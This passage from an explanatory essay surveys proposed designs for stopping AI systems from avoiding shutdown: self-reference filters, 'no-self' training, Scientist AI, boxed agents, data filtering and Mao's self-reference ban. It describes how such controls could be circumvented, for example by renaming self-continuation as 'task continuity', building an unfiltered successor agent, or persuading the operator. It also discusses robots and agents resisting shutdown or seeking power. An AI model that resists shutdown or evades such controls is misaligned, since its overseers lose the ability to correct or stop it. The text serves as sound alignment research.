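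Rubi and Johannes prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists to one that does but answers questions about an imaginary world, though they think the first is much harder to build. Developers would need interpretability tools good enough to find and remove the oracle's concept of itself, or training data so heavily censored that it could never infer its own existence. A fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to do so. They think either method could make the oracle less capable, but give no measurements. The wider problem remains open, and *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) calls on researchers to investigate and manage it.

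### What later designs remove

Other proposals remove something different, and not all of them try to prevent self-location.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered language-model agent (2023) | Statements in which the agent refers to itself | Its goal and its ability to act |
| "No-self" training | The tendency to act as one lasting agent | Knowledge of what it is |
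| Scientist AI (2025) | Goals and actions of its own | A detailed world-model |
| Boxed agent (2020) | Any reward that depends on events outside the box | A goal, a world-model and possibly full self-knowledge |
| Training without text about AI | Most facts about AI systems | The ability to learn such facts later |

A LessWrong post from December 2023 extended Byrnes's idea to agents built on a language model. The model checks each thought it produces for references to the system itself, and the program discards any thought that contains one and requests another. The same model does both jobs so that the generator can't produce a reference too subtle for the checker to detect. Some self-protective thoughts, such as "prevent internet outages", don't refer to the system, so a separate call to the model explains the reason for every action, and the program checks the explanation too. Everything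 the agent remembers goes into a permanent record, and if the checker ever finds a self-reference there, the program shuts the agent down.

The writer expects missed references to be discovered eventually, because the record only grows. If the checker had an independent 20% chance of catching each reference, it would have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misses one disguised reference will probably miss the next one of the same kind.

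The filter would also need at least one extra call for each thought, and it would prevent the agent from reasoning about its own thinking, which a commenter considered a real loss. Anybody could destroy the agent by telling it what it is. The writer therefore recommends the design for work such as programming and scientific research, but not for cars or household appliances, which have to represent themselves. The filter would not stop an agent from seeking power for the sake of its task. Such an agent might try to take over the world, but it wouldn't try to save the company that owns its hardware from bankruptcy. It might also build a second agent without a filter. The post reports no tests of the design.

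Developers often train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. *No-self as an alignment target* proposes a fourth principle, taken from the Buddhist teaching that there is no permanent self. A model trained on this principle would regard itself as ending with each reply, but would still end the reply when that was appropriate. The post suggests measuring how much text a model produces before it stops, under prompts designed to make it think about itself, and testing whether its persona stays the same across branches of a conversation. Most language models start each conversation afresh, so the tests would have to use systems with a lasting memory.

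No-self training doesn't prevent self-location. A model that thinks "I end when this reply ends" has located itself precisely. The training is supposed to remove the model's attachment to continuing. A commenter objected that this isn't enough, because somebody who doesn't mind dying may still resist death to finish something. The delivery robot behaved like this when it avoided the beam only because of the parcel. Another commenter feared that training a model to have no self would make it think about its self more.

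Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data, and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and would explain the world without acting in it. Of the four premises needed to turn the theorem into a plan, this design mainly targets the aim premise. The system might know that people can switch off a certain computer, and even that it runs on that computer, but still have no use for the information.

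The main drawback is that people want systems that get things done. A commenter on Byrnes's original proposal predicted that if anybody built a powerful world-model without an agent, somebody else would soon use it to build an agent. This wouldn't be hard, because a short program could query the model for which of a hundred actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. If the goal required the computer to keep running, this loop could make the whole system avoid shutdown, as the added rule did for the prover. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm, which would keep some of the benefits of agents.

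*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that pursues a goal and may know everything about its situation. The agent shares a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and the agent cares only about reward within the current episode. Anything it arranged outside the room would come too late to affect that reward, so it has no reason to acquire money or computers there, however well it understands what they could do.

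Unlike the oracle, this agent would be safe even if it had located itself, provided that the box holds and the agent has learned that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues prove their result only in the limit, after enough learning. The design also rules out a lot of useful work. The agent can propose a plan and persuade the operator that it is good, but it can't be rewarded for how the plan turns out next year. It is therefore trained to produce what looks good to the operator, which may not be what works. It could also still try to influence the operator during the episode.

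Developers could also remove text about AI from the training data, as Tice and colleagues did. Their filtered model chose fewer self-serving actions, but the prompts identified it as an AI, so the test doesn't show whether it could have worked this out itself. Filtering also has a drawback that general ability tests could easily miss. A model that has read almost nothing about AI is less able to help with AI research and to tell users what it can't do. Developers who wanted it to do these things would have to put some of the information back, and a model that can search the web could find the rest.

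### A ban that the system gets around by renaming

Mao takes the idea of removing self-reference further in *Existential Indifference*, a speculative proposal by a single author from June 2026. It describes a system that is indifferent to its own continuation. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the system is running in one of them and not in the other. Let U be how much the system values a state, and G how well its final goal is achieved there. The system is indifferent if, for every such pair:

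U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

This condition excludes a system that values its own survival as an end in itself, but very little else. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips meets the condition, because its U and G are the same, and instrumental convergence is about exactly this kind of machine. Mao accepts that an indifferent system may keep itself running when doing so better serves its goal.

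Mao answers such reasoning with a rule called the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint. The system may reason about what best serves its goal, but its plans may not include the variable "I continue to exist." Mao presents this as a structural prohibition rather than a preference, because other considerations can outweigh a preference.

Mao also identifies the rule's main weakness, which is that a capable planner could reason about "resource availability", "task continuity" or "operational integrity" instead. If such a variable is high when the system is running and low when it isn't, a plan that protects the variable also protects the system, and the prohibition never applies. This can happen even if the planner isn't trying to evade the rule. The robot in the corridor took the detour whatever engineers called its halted state, so banning the phrase "my existence" would not have changed its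 route. The filtered agent has the same problem with "prevent internet outages", unless its required explanation mentions the system.

Mao suggests two solutions. The first is to bar the system from using any variable that changes along with its own operation, whatever the variable is called. The second is a proof that no renaming can get around the rule. Mao offers neither a working version of the ban nor a proof, and calls this an open problem. The paper's experiments score the wording of 600 texts written by AI models and show that training on 500 synthetic examples changes that wording. They don't test the rule or show how a model would respond to a shutdown.

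The broader ban may also remove too much. In the first version of the corridor, the parcel arrives only if the robot isn't halted. A planner that couldn't use any variable that changes with the robot's operation therefore couldn't consider whether the parcel would arrive, and would have no basis for choosing between the routes. The ban would do less damage if a colleague were ready to finish the delivery, but then the planner would already have little reason to avoid the beam.
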